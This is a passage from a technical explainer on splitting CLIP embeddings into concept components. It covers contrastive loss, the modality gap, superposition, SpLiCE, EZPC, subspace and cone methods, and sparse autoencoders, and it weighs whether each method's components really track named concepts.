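# Separating CLIP Embeddings into Concepts: Methods, and Whether the Components Track Individual Concepts

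## What a CLIP embedding is and what it means to separate it into concepts

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pretraining) is a model that OpenAI released in 2021. It turns a picture or a piece of text into a list of several hundred numbers, called an *embedding*. Picture and text embeddings share one space, and a photograph of a dog has an embedding closer to that of "a photo of a dog" than to that of "a photo of a car". Other software uses these embeddings to classify, search for, caption and generate images.

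One embedding mixes everything the model has encoded about an image, such as the animal, the snow it stands in and perhaps the lighting, and none of its numbers is labeled. Separating the embedding into concepts means rewriting it as a sum of *components*, such as "dog", "snow" and "striped". Each component is a direction in the embedding space together with the amount of it present. A *concept* is a property that a person can name and check in the image, such as an object, a part, a texture or a scene. Several methods produce such components and label them with words, but a component labeled "dog" may not represent dogs, or may also represent other things.

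### Contrastive training

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which pairs an image encoder with a text encoder. The encoders are separate networks with separate weights, but both output an embedding, a vector with the same number of entries (512 in a common version) scaled to length one. All embeddings therefore lie on a sphere and differ only in direction. CLIP measures how close two embeddings are by their *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For vectors of length one, this equals the dot product, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

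Training proceeds in batches of N images with their captions. The encoders produce N image vectors x and N text vectors y, and comparing each image with each caption gives an N × N table of cosines. The N entries on the diagonal belong to true pairs. The other N² − N set an image beside a caption that belongs to a different image. For each row, the loss function converts the cosines into probabilities and penalises a low probability for the true caption:

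$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}\to\text{text}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

A second term applies the same calculation down the columns, to match an image to each caption, and the total loss is the average of the two terms. Lowering the loss raises the cosine of each true pair relative to the false pairs in its row and column. The *temperature* τ controls how much small differences in cosine affect the probabilities. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, give its value in CLIP as 0.07 at the start of training and 0.01 at the end. Dividing by 0.01 multiplies every cosine by 100, so a caption whose cosine is 0.03 higher than another's is about twenty times as probable.

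After training, text vectors can serve as an image classifier. In a toy space with three dimensions instead of 512, a photograph of a large dog beside a small cat might have the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0).

| Text | Text vector | Cosine with the image | Probability at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a dog" | (0.28, 0, 0.96) | 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.224 | 78% |
| "a photo of a cat" | (0, 0.352, 0.936) | 0.6 × 0.352 = 0.211 | 22% |
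| "a photo of a car" | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | practically 0% |

At a temperature of 1, the same cosines would give 36, 35 and 29%. Each text vector acts as the weights for one class in a linear classifier, so a new set of words makes a new classifier without any labelled images. Researchers call this *zero-shot classification*. Only the differences between the labels' cosines affect the result, so a cosine of 0.22 is enough for the right label if the other labels score lower.

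### The modality gap

In the toy example the third entry is large in every text and zero in the image. Real CLIP embeddings show a comparable split. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) embedded 5,000 captioned photographs from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and found that the images and captions occupied two completely separate regions. The embeddings lie on a sphere of radius one, and the centres of the two regions were 0.82 apart. Each region is also a narrow cone. The average cosine was 0.47 between two image embeddings and 0.51 between two text embeddings, whereas it would be zero for vectors spread evenly over the sphere. They named this separation the *modality gap* and also found it in models for video, medical images and amino-acid sequences, and even in models with random weights. Mager and colleagues still describe it in CLIP-style models in 2026. Researchers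 still disagree about its cause, and *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes reports that narrowing it after training can hurt performance.

Zero-shot classification works despite the gap between image and text embeddings. If all images share one offset and all texts share another, the two offsets together add the same constant to every image–text cosine, and that constant cancels when the loss converts cosines into probabilities.

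Describing an image with text vectors is harder. In the toy space, no positive mixture of the three texts reaches a cosine above 0.23 with the photograph, because every text adds its large third entry to the mixture. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, where they write image embeddings as positive mixtures of word embeddings. They addressed it by subtracting the average image from the images and the average word from the words before comparing them. In the toy example, subtracting the average text shrinks the third entries from about 0.95 to less than 0.04.

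The gap between image and text embeddings can also make labels less reliable. *TEVI* (2026) describes a practice from 2024 of naming a learned component after the text embedding closest to its direction. If the component lies among the image embeddings, even the closest text embedding may be far away. The component is still named after the closest word in the list, even if the list doesn't contain the right word.

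### Concepts as directions

Studies define "concept" differently. Bhalla and colleagues count anything that one or two words can express. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, use the attributes that human annotators recorded for each image, such as the pattern on a bird's belly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write about "features" of neural networks in general. They hesitate to require that a human can understand a feature, because a network may rely on regularities nobody has named. A component can therefore follow a real regularity in the images and still fail every test based on human labels.

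A representation is *disentangled* when each underlying factor has its own component and changing one factor leaves the other components alone. It is *entangled* when the factors share components. The toy photograph (0.8, 0.6, 0) is disentangled, with dog in the first entry and cat in the second. Rotating the whole space by 45 degrees in the plane of those two entries turns the photograph into (0.99, −0.14, 0), and each of the first two entries then responds to both dogs and cats. If the text vectors rotate along with the images, every cosine stays the same, and so does the loss. Contrastive training therefore gives no reason to expect a single entry of a CLIP embedding to mean anything. Elhage and colleagues say that such a space has no privileged basis.

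*Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under stated assumptions, contrastive training recovers the content that an image and its caption share, but only as a block. The factors within the block may be thoroughly mixed, and strict disentanglement requires recovering each one separately.

A unit that responds to several unrelated concepts is *polysemantic*, and one that responds to a single concept is *monosemantic*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names. This could happen because the axes of the space don't line up with the concepts' directions, in which case the right rotation would fix it. The problem is harder to fix if there are more concepts than dimensions. The vocabulary that Bhalla and colleagues assembled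 for CLIP has 15,000 entries, while a 512-dimensional space has at most 512 directions at right angles to one another. The size of the vocabulary does not prove that CLIP stores that many concepts, but it gives an idea of the mismatch.

*Superposition* means storing more concepts than there are dimensions, in directions that overlap. Elhage and colleagues produced it in very small networks that had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the networks kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, they kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

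Features arranged this way interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at strength 1 also registers as 0.31 on each neighbour. The arrangement works well when features are rare, since two are seldom active at once, and when later processing can filter out the small false readings or work despite them. High-dimensional spaces can hold far more features with little interference than the plane can, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over from their toy networks to real ones.

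If CLIP embeddings are in superposition, no rotation can give every concept its own axis. A decomposition then needs more components than dimensions, and any embedding has infinitely many exact decompositions. Methods narrow the choice by requiring the amounts of nearly all components to be zero. Some methods take the components' directions from a word list, and others, such as sparse autoencoders, learn them from the embeddings.

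Nearly all of these methods share one assumption: concepts are directions, and directions add. In symbols,

$$z \approx a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots + a_k d_k$$

where z is the embedding, each d is the direction of a concept and each a is the amount present. The assumption concerns only this last step. Recognising a dog in a grid of pixels can be as nonlinear as it likes, provided that the result enters the embedding as a multiple of one fixed vector.

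Bhalla and colleagues consider linearity their most critical assumption and ran a quick check of it. They placed two pictures in opposite corners of a blank image and tried to rebuild the embedding of the whole from the embeddings of the two pictures. For ImageNet photographs, the best weights were each near one half, and the rebuilt vector had a cosine of 0.76 with the real one. This supports addition only roughly, since a cosine of 0.76 leaves about 42% of the squared length unexplained. The narrow cone also raises the cosine. If any two images have a cosine of 0.47, as in the measurements of Liang and colleagues, the best weighted sum of two unrelated photographs' embeddings would already have a cosine of about 0.55 with the embedding of the whole. The check also combines whole pictures, which is easier than combining "red" with "cube". *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope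 Lens* (2022) questions the assumption in principle, arguing that treating features as single directions can yield only a partial understanding of nonlinear networks.

### Five meanings of "this component tracks this concept"

Suppose a method returns a component and someone labels it "dog". The claim that this component tracks dogs can mean at least five things, and each needs a different kind of test.

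A component can track a concept by detecting it, for example by being active when an image contains a dog and inactive otherwise. Testing this requires labelled images. Klotz and colleagues compare when each component is active with human annotations and score the match by F1, which is high only if the component rarely fires without the concept and rarely misses it. Correlated concepts can make this test misleading. Most photographs with a leash also contain a dog, so a component for leashes can pass as a fairly good dog detector.

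A looser definition of tracking a concept is coherence, which means that people see a single theme in the images that activate the component most strongly. Checking this doesn't require a labeled dataset, but the top images give little information about the many that activate the component weakly or, if the theme is dogs, about the dogs it misses. The viewer also chooses the level of description. Ten images of dalmatians could stand for dogs, spots, or black and white.

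Selective response is tested by changing only one concept in an image and checking whether the component changes with it. If the dog is removed and the leash is left, the value of a leash component should stay the same. Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing model to build such pairs, for instance the same bird with a solid and then a striped belly. With one type of sparse autoencoder, larger dictionaries did better on detection, matching the annotations more closely, but worse on selective response to the edits.

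The fourth meaning is control, which researchers test by editing a component inside the embedding and measuring the effect downstream. Deleting "dog" should stop a classifier from detecting the dog without changing its output for the sofa. *TEVI* tests this separately, checking first whether a component encodes its assigned concept and then whether masking it removes information about that attribute. A component can pass the first check and fail the second. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), which builds on work with language models rather than CLIP, found that concepts were largely disentangled by correlational measures, but that steering the top feature for one concept often had significant effects on many others.

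Finally, a component may recur, meaning that a second training run from a different random start finds it again. *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues, 2025) measures recurrence by pairing the directions from two runs so that their total similarity is as high as possible. A component that appears in only one run may be an accident of that run. But recurrence alone doesn't show what a component means, because one that blends dogs with leashes can recur as long as the training images show the two together.

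All five claims concern a single component or a small group of components. A much weaker claim is that the embedding as a whole contains information about a concept. Researchers test this with a *linear probe*, a linear classifier trained with labels on the fixed embeddings, which can use every entry at once. In the rotated toy space, a probe would easily detect dogs, although neither of the two mixed entries tracks them. Klotz and colleagues trained probes on the same CLIP embeddings as their sparse autoencoders, and the probes matched the annotations far better than the autoencoders' components did. Part of that difference arises because the probes were trained with labels and the autoencoders were not. Still, a CLIP embedding can contain a lot of information about an attribute even when no single component isolates it.

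## Decomposition into concepts named in advance

A linear probe needs labelled images for every concept it detects. A method can avoid this by using CLIP's text embeddings of a list of words as a *dictionary*, a set of directions from which it rebuilds embeddings. Each direction is called an *atom*, and here each atom is labelled with its word before any images are used. SpLiCE (Bhalla et al.) works this way, and later methods use it as a baseline.

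### How SpLiCE builds its dictionary

Bhalla and colleagues wanted a vocabulary that would suit any task, so they took it from LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web images used to train many CLIP models. They filtered out unsafe captions and kept the 10,000 most frequent single words and the 5,000 most frequent two-word phrases. While selecting these, they removed near-duplicates so that no two atoms have a cosine similarity above 0.9. They also dropped any phrase whose embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average of its two words, since the words alone can express it.

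The exact source of the words matters little. In a test on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, 10,000 words from the MSCOCO captions performed almost the same as 10,000 from LAION. Cutting either list to 5,000 words lowered zero-shot accuracy.

Because of the modality gap, the method centres each modality before comparing them. With g for the text encoder, f for the image encoder and σ for scaling a vector to length one, the atoms and the image become

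$$c_i = \sigma\big(g(\text{word}_i)-\mu_{\text{words}}\big), \qquad z = \sigma\big(f(\text{image})-\mu_{\text{images}}\big)$$

The first mean is over the vocabulary and the second is over the MSCOCO training images. Centring might remove content along with the gap, so Bhalla and colleagues decomposed the image mean. The resulting words were "flickr", "posed", "pics", "angle view" and "last post", which suggests that the mean mostly encodes that an image is a photograph from the web.

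### The optimisation

Let C be the matrix with the atoms as its columns and w the list of amounts, one per atom. Ideally SpLiCE would find the w with the fewest nonzero entries that still rebuilds the embedding well:

$$\min_{w\ge 0}\ \|w\|_0 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \cos(z,\,Cw)\ \ge\ 1-\epsilon$$

The symbol ‖w‖₀ stands for the number of nonzero entries. Minimising a count means searching through combinations of atoms, which is hopeless with 15,000 of them. SpLiCE replaces the count with the sum of the amounts, ‖w‖₁, and solves

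$$\min_{w\ge 0}\ \|Cw-z\|_2^2 + 2\lambda\|w\|_1$$

This problem is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, and the penalty still pushes most amounts to exactly zero. A larger λ gives a shorter list. Bhalla and colleagues recommend 10 to 30 concepts per image, partly because people describe objects with up to about 20 properties and best follow explanations with fewer than 32 concepts. To return to CLIP's original space, the method rescales the result, adds the image mean back and rescales again.

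The amounts cannot be negative. A negative amount of "tiger" has no obvious meaning, and CLIP doesn't place even antonyms in opposite directions. Across 71 pairs of antonyms, the average cosine was 0.72 before centring and 0.14 after, whereas opposite vectors have a cosine of −1. A word and its negation with "not" also point in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.87 before centring and 0.61 after. When Bhalla and colleagues allowed negative amounts, the rebuilt embeddings were slightly closer to the originals, but the concepts matched human captions less well because many of the negative ones named things that were not in the picture.

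### When such a decomposition exists

Bhalla and colleagues describe an image or a caption as the product of two hidden causes. One is a list of amounts of concepts, and the other is everything non-semantic, such as camera orientation and lighting in a picture or the choice between synonyms in a text. Four conditions are then sufficient for a sparse decomposition:

1. Every image and text contains only a few concepts.
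2. The embedding depends on the concepts and not on the non-semantic causes.
3. The embedding is a linear function of the amounts of the concepts.
4. An image and a text with the same concepts have the same embedding.

Their proof also needs a fifth assumption, that each concept's direction is the embedding of its word. Without it, an image could still be a short sum of concept directions, but the word list would not contain those directions and the labels would be wrong.

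Nobody claims that the conditions hold exactly. The modality gap violates the fourth, and centring only compensates for it. SpLiCE's own output casts doubt on the second. Its decompositions include "macro shot" for a close-up and "blackandwhite bw" for a monochrome picture, although under the conditions the embedding should ignore camera and lighting.

The check with two pasted pictures tests the third condition. Results on CIFAR-100 and on MIT States, a set of photographs of objects in different states, were almost identical to those on ImageNet. Joining two captions gave a better fit, with a cosine of 0.88 against 0.76 for pictures, but the fit for pictures is the one that matters for SpLiCE. The first caption received an average weight of 0.59 and the second 0.47, which hints that word order affects the embedding. A plain sum cannot represent that effect.

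### How the dictionary and the penalty shape the answer

Even if all the conditions held, the list of concepts would not follow from the embedding alone. Take a two-dimensional space with three atoms: dog at (1, 0), snow at (0, 1) and puppy at (0.8, 0.6). An image has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). Two exact decompositions are available:

| Decomposition | Rebuilt embedding | Sum of amounts |
|---|---|---|
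| 1.0 puppy | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.0 |
| 0.8 dog + 0.6 snow | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.4 |

Any blend of the two is also exact, with weights that sum to between 1.0 and 1.4. The L1 penalty increases with this sum, so the solver returns only "puppy". With λ = 0.2, the penalty reduces the weight on "puppy" from 1.0 to 0.8. If "puppy" is missing from the word list, the solver returns 0.6 dog and 0.4 snow for the same image, and the rebuilt direction still has a cosine of 0.998 with the original. Snow therefore appears in the second decomposition but not the first, although the image and its embedding are the same.

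If concepts add, then (0.8, 0.6) is also the embedding of a photograph of a grown dog in the snow. SpLiCE would label it "puppy" and give "snow" a coefficient of zero, even though the photograph shows snow. If the photograph had more snow and its embedding moved to (0.6, 0.8), the exact decomposition with the smallest sum of coefficients would be 0.75 puppy plus 0.35 snow. The snow coefficient is less than half the embedding's 0.8 component in the snow direction, because "puppy" already accounts for the rest. A coefficient in a sparse code measures how much of an atom is still needed after the other atoms' contributions are counted.

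Pruning would not prevent this. The cosine between "puppy" and "dog" is 0.8, below the limit of 0.9. The rule that removes phrases close to the average of their words applies only to two-word entries, so it would delete a redundant "snowy dog" but not "puppy".

Something similar seems to happen with real images. Bhalla and colleagues labelled the active concepts by part of speech and found that nouns dominate on every dataset they tried, while verbs and adjectives are few and have small weights. They suspect that nouns replace the other concepts, since "lemon" is a shorter way to write "yellow" and "fruit". If they are right, the "yellow" component can be zero for a picture of a lemon even though the embedding contains the colour. Sparsity would then make the decomposition easier to read but less reliable for detecting individual concepts.

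### High accuracy with a poor reconstruction

SpLiCE's rebuilt embeddings classify images nearly as well as the original CLIP embeddings but point in noticeably different directions. With 20 to 35 concepts per image, zero-shot accuracy was 86% on Caltech101, a set of object photographs, compared with 90% for CLIP. It was 66% compared with 67% on the scenes of SUN397, and 83% compared with 92% on the photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007. But embeddings rebuilt from the dictionary of words often had no higher cosine similarity to the originals than those rebuilt from 15,000 random directions.

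Both results can hold because zero-shot classification uses only a small part of the embedding. Suppose that after centring, "dog" points along (1, 0, 0) and "cat" along (0, 1, 0), and that an image has the embedding (0.5, 0.2, 0.84). Both labels are zero in the third entry, where the image's value is largest. Rebuilding the image from the two words gives 0.5 dog plus 0.2 cat, which has a cosine of only 0.54 with the image. The scores for "dog" and "cat" keep the same ratio, so the predicted class is the same.

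Bhalla and colleagues interpret the missing part as non-semantic "noise". This is possible, but the two measurements don't establish it. The missing part could equally contain concepts that the vocabulary lacks, or visual properties that no class label in the test depends on. Zero-shot accuracy would be high in all of these cases. Accuracy also depends on whether the dictionary contains words close to the class names. Many ImageNet classes are animals such as the red-breasted merganser, which two common words cannot describe, and accuracy rose considerably once Bhalla and colleagues added the class names to the dictionary.

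*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger loss for SpLiCE, run with its default settings on an older CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder. On 100 ImageNet classes, SpLiCE scored 38.9%, against 69.3% for CLIP. On CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, it scored 7.0%, against 47.4%. Each score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on the 80% of classes available to methods that require training and one on the other 20%. The default penalty may have produced shorter lists of concepts than in the original tests. Bird species also differ in fine details that common words from web captions describe poorly.

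### A learned projection

Ozdemir and colleagues propose a method, EZPC, that keeps a list of named concepts but lets training adjust their directions. It starts with a matrix A whose columns are the text embeddings of several thousand phrases, such as "has feathers" or "made of metal". The phrases come from lists that the language model GPT-3 wrote for the class names of each dataset. The method multiplies both the image embedding v and the embedding t of a class label by A. With a_j for column j, the score of the class is

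$$\text{score} = \sum_j (v\cdot a_j)(t\cdot a_j)$$

Each term is one concept's contribution, and it is large when both the image and the label match that concept. The ten largest terms are the explanation.

Training minimises two losses. The *matching loss* is the mean squared distance between the columns of A and their initial text embeddings. The *reconstruction loss* penalises differences between the class probabilities that A produces and those of the original CLIP. A coefficient λ (unrelated to SpLiCE's λ) sets the weight of the reconstruction loss.

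EZPC's accuracy was about one point lower than CLIP's on CIFAR-100, the 100 ImageNet classes, CUB and the scenes of Places365, and about five points lower on the full ImageNet. EZPC is also faster than SpLiCE, because it needs one matrix multiplication, while SpLiCE solves an optimisation problem for every image. On the same hardware, EZPC took 5.9 milliseconds per image and SpLiCE took 339.

Unlike a sparse code, a projection takes the dot product of the image embedding with each concept separately, so one concept can't reduce another's value. In the puppy example, it would initially give the embedding (0.8, 0.6) a value of 0.8 for dog, 0.6 for snow and 1.0 for puppy. However, all related concepts get nonzero values, and adding up the concepts weighted by these values no longer rebuilds the embedding.

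Ozdemir and colleagues call the explanations faithful by construction, because the concepts' contributions add up exactly to the class score. This doesn't show that the concepts are labeled correctly. The scores depend on A only through the product AAᵀ, so rotating the concept space, like rotating CLIP's own space, changes no prediction. But the rotation mixes the columns of A, so that "has feathers" becomes a mixture of thousands of phrases. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the labels are correct, since only the matching loss ties each column to its phrase.

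The experiments with λ fit this account. Raising λ from 1 to 100 improved accuracy from 68.2% to 69.2%, but unrelated concepts then appeared among the top ten. Some appear even at the usual settings. The explanation for a cardinal, a red bird, includes "a red crest on the head" but also "a pack of dholes", which are wild dogs. For an image of the sea, the top concepts include a hammock and a paddleboard, neither of which is in the picture. Each concept's contribution is the image's value for that concept multiplied by the label's, so a phrase that strongly matches the word "sea" can rank high even if it only weakly matches the image.

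Ozdemir and colleagues tested whether a concept responds to the right part of an image by applying A to the features of separate image patches and comparing the resulting maps with outlines of the birds in CUB. They tested two concepts on all the images of one species, the indigo bunting. For "a blue-gray body", the strongest response fell on the bird in 96.7% of images, and about half of the total response lay inside the outline. For "a red face", which the species lacks, the figures were 1.7% and 3%.

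This shows that the two concepts behave differently in the expected direction, but the test covers only one species out of 200 and one concept of each kind. The outline covers the whole bird, so a component that responded to birds in general, or to anything blue, would do as well as one for blue-gray bodies. Telling these apart would require images of red birds and of blue objects that are not birds, as well as outlines of body parts.

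### Concepts defined by examples

A single direction represents some concepts poorly. "Animal" covers dogs, horses and elephants, and a method that reduces all of them to one vector loses the differences between them. An older approach gives each concept, or group of concepts, a *subspace*, which consists of several directions and all their combinations. Researchers use labelled examples to choose the subspace.

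*Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) uses a linear projection to separate what an image shows from what is written in it. CLIP mixes the two, so its embedding of an apple with an "iPad" label stuck to it is rather like that of an iPad. But CLIP can also match pictures of nonsense strings to the right text, so some of its ability to read must not depend on meaning. The paper tests whether the projection can isolate this part of the ability.

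They trained two projections on ImageNet photographs, their class names, random strings, pictures of those strings, and the same photographs with the strings printed on them. The first projection, for spelling, places a string close to any picture that contains it and places photographs far from their class names. The second does the reverse. The spelling projection worked best with 64 of the 512 dimensions. With it, the share of nonsense strings that CLIP matched correctly rose from 62% to 88%, while accuracy at recognising objects in photographs fell from 57% to almost zero.

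The projection for visual content separates it from written text less well. On 180 photographs of objects with misleading words attached, it raised accuracy from 49.4% to 77.2%, although training used only artificially printed text. On ordinary ImageNet photographs it lowered accuracy from 56.7% to 50.4%, so it also removed information that helps to recognise objects. Images generated with its guidance still contained traces of lettering.

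*Parts of speech* offer a finer division, on the idea that nouns name objects while adjectives describe appearance. *Parts of Speech–Grounded Subspaces in Vision-Language Models* (2023) takes its examples from WordNet, a lexical database, with about 112,000 nouns, 18,000 adjectives, 7,000 verbs and 4,000 adverbs, leaving out any word that belongs to more than one class. If X_i holds the embeddings of the words in class i, the method looks for perpendicular directions W that maximise

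$$(1-\lambda)\,\|W^\top X_i\|^2-\lambda\sum_{j\ne i}\|W^\top X_j\|^2$$

The first term rewards directions in which the target class has large values, and the second penalises directions in which the other classes do. The best W consists of the leading eigenvectors of a single matrix, so it can be computed exactly, without iterative training. The method works with a flat approximation to the sphere around the average embedding, because projecting the embeddings directly would move them off the sphere.

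Words had large values in the subspace of their own class and much smaller ones in the others. Classifying images within the noun subspace raised zero-shot accuracy on 14 of 15 datasets, for instance from 56.5 to 57.8% on ImageNet. But that subspace had 500 of the full space's 512 dimensions, so the gain shows that dropping 12 directions helps with recognising objects and is little evidence that the remaining 500 represent only objects.

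A subspace for all nouns is also much too coarse to be a concept. Li, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)*, learn a separate region for each of 4 to 20 labels, depending on the dataset. They write an image embedding x as

$$x \approx B_1\alpha_1 + B_2\alpha_2 + \dots + B_S\alpha_S$$

Here S is the number of labels, B_j holds a small set of atoms for label j (5 to 20 in the experiments), and α_j holds their non-negative amounts. The non-negative mixtures of the atoms in B_j form a *cone*. The component for "animal" can lie anywhere in the animal cone, so different animals can have different components.

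Training uses labelled images and forces α_j to zero whenever label j is absent from the image. It alternates between finding the best amounts for fixed atoms and the best atoms for fixed amounts. A second version trains a small neural network to produce the amounts directly. Training uses no word embeddings, so the directions come from images and the modality gap doesn't arise. When there are no labelled images, another version takes its labels from CLIP's own zero-shot classification.

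Li and colleagues tested the cones by image search. Given a photograph containing a dog and the label "animal", the system computes the photograph's animal component and ranks other images by their cosine similarity to it. The score is mean average precision over the top 20 results, which is 1 when all 20 are relevant. They scored the results once by the general label, counting any animal as relevant, and once by a finer label not used in training, counting only other dogs. The table gives the two scores in that order for a CLIP model with 512 dimensions. The CIFAR-100 images are collages of two or three pictures on a black background.

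| Search by | MSCOCO | PASCAL VOC 2012 | CIFAR-100 collages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole embedding | 0.79 / 0.67 | 0.85 / 0.77 | 0.53 / 0.36 |
| SpLiCE, words grouped by label | 0.68 / 0.54 | 0.85 / 0.80 | 0.54 / 0.32 |
| SLiCC, labelled images | 0.93 / 0.74 | 0.95 / 0.84 | 0.80 / 0.52 |
| SLiCC, network version | 0.96 / 0.77 | 0.99 / 0.85 | 0.87 / 0.61 |
| SLiCC, labels from CLIP | 0.89 / 0.67 | 0.93 / 0.81 | 0.70 / 0.38 |

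The cones find the named concept much better than the whole embedding does, and they keep part of the difference between dogs and horses. The comparison with SpLiCE favors SLiCC, because SLiCC learned from labelled images of the same kind. When the labels come from CLIP, their quality depends on how accurately CLIP classifies the images. On pairs of handwritten digits, the version that uses CLIP's labels scored 0.24, compared with 0.69 for the whole embedding.

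A component can score well in search even if it contains more than its concept. The dictionary version in the table projects the image onto one cone and ignores the others, so the animal component may include anything that resembles animals, even their usual surroundings. Li and colleagues also tried fitting the cones for all the labels in the image at once, which separates the concepts more strictly. On MSCOCO this lowered the finer score from 0.74 to 0.66, slightly below the whole embedding. They conclude that information not specific to a concept helps the search. On the collages, where pictures are combined at random and context doesn't help, the stricter separation raised the finer score from 0.52 to 0.56. It also helped a little on PASCAL VOC, so context is probably not the only reason the results differ. Every query in these tests contained the concept, so the scores don't show how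 the animal component behaves when there is no animal.

### What a label chosen in advance guarantees

Choosing the words first guarantees every component a readable name that stays the same across images and datasets. With SpLiCE, a second run with the same dictionary and penalty also reproduces the same components, because the atoms are fixed text embeddings. So for these methods, getting the same component again is not evidence that it is real.

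Each direction gets its name from the word whose embedding was used, or from the labels on a set of images. Its coefficient measures how useful the direction is for reconstructing a particular embedding, which may differ from how much of the named concept the image shows. When Bhalla and colleagues averaged the decompositions of ImageNet's kimono pictures, "doll" was the seventh strongest concept, although all the pictures showed real people. They attribute this to a bias in CLIP or in the captions it was trained on. The coefficient may well describe the embedding accurately even when it is wrong about the picture.

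Components trained on image labels can also mix the named concept with related ones. Li and colleagues looked up the words closest to each of their cones. For "animal", the closest are "dogs" and "horses", as expected. For "accessory", a group in MSCOCO that includes umbrellas, they are "rainy", "rain" and "rainfall". Although its training labels were correct, the "accessory" cone seems to represent rainy weather as well as umbrellas.

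Words can also be ambiguous. *Parts of Speech–Grounded Subspaces in Vision-Language Models* gives the example of "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. A word list has one atom for both meanings, so even a coefficient that tracked the word perfectly would respond to two unrelated concepts.

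## Decomposition into components learned from data

A method that uses a word list can find only the concepts on the list. The alternative is to learn the directions from the embeddings and name them afterwards.

Researchers look for new directions in the embedding space because the units CLIP already has do not reliably correspond to single concepts. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh and colleagues found some neurons in CLIP's image encoder that respond to one subject in several forms. One responds to photographs of spiders, pictures of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". Even this neuron combines an animal with a comic-book hero, and other neurons respond to unrelated concepts. The coordinates of the final embedding are even less likely to match single concepts, because rotating the whole space leaves the contrastive loss unchanged. Most methods allow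 more directions than the embedding has coordinates, since there may be more concepts than dimensions.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that learns to copy embeddings through a hidden layer. The hidden layer usually has several times as many units as the embedding has coordinates, but a rule sets nearly all of them to zero for any one image. Each hidden unit is a *latent*. With m latents, the network computes

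$$a = \Pi(Wz+b), \qquad \hat z = a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots + a_m d_m$$

The left-hand formula is the encoder. For each latent, W has one row of weights and b has one offset, or bias. The encoder takes the dot product of the embedding z with each row and adds the bias, and the activation rule Π sets most of the resulting amounts to zero. The right-hand formula is the decoder, which multiplies each remaining amount by its latent's direction d and sums the products. The directions are the atoms of a learned dictionary, and the amounts are the sparse code.

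Training adjusts W, b and the directions together to lower the squared distance between the copy ẑ and the original z over a large set of embeddings. It uses no labels or words. Papadimitriou and colleagues also limit the length of each direction to at most one. Without such a limit, training could lower a penalty on large amounts by shrinking the amounts and lengthening the directions to compensate.

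To see what the activation rule does, suppose an autoencoder has learned the pentagon from *Toy Models of Superposition*, with five concepts in two dimensions, and its encoder weights equal its decoder directions. An image that shows only a dog has the embedding (1, 0). The table gives the amounts under four activation rules.

| Latent and direction | Dot product | ReLU | ReLU, bias −0.31 | JumpReLU, threshold 0.4 | TopK, k = 2 |
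|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| snow (0.31, 0.95) | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| car (−0.81, 0.59) | −0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| boat (−0.81, −0.59) | −0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| tree (0.31, −0.95) | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rebuilt embedding | | (1.19, 0) | (0.69, 0) | (1, 0) | (1.10, 0.29) |
| Squared error | | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

*ReLU* sets negative values to zero and keeps positive ones, so the small false readings for snow and tree remain. A bias of −0.31 removes them but also lowers the dog reading by 0.31. ReLU autoencoders usually get their sparsity from an L1 penalty like the one in SpLiCE, which likewise shrinks correct readings along with false ones.

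*JumpReLU* avoids the shrinkage by setting values below a threshold to zero and leaving those above it unchanged. *TopK* keeps the k largest values for each embedding, so the researcher chooses the number of active latents directly. For this image, k = 1 would reconstruct its embedding exactly, but k = 2 would add a latent for snow or tree even though the image has only one concept.

*BatchTopK* applies the budget to a whole batch of embeddings, so some images can have more active latents than others. Suppose a second image has a dog and snow, each at strength 1, and its embedding is (1.31, 0.95). Its dot products are 1.31 for both dog and snow and negative for the rest. A budget of three latents for the two images correctly keeps dog in the first image and dog and snow in the second.

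The second image also shows a weakness of encoding in one step. The amounts come out as 1.31 instead of 1 because the dog and snow atoms overlap, so each concept adds to the other's amount. A bias of −0.31 would correct this image but make the first one wrong. SpLiCE fits the atoms jointly for each image, which is slower but handles such overlaps better.

### Dictionary size, splitting and absorption

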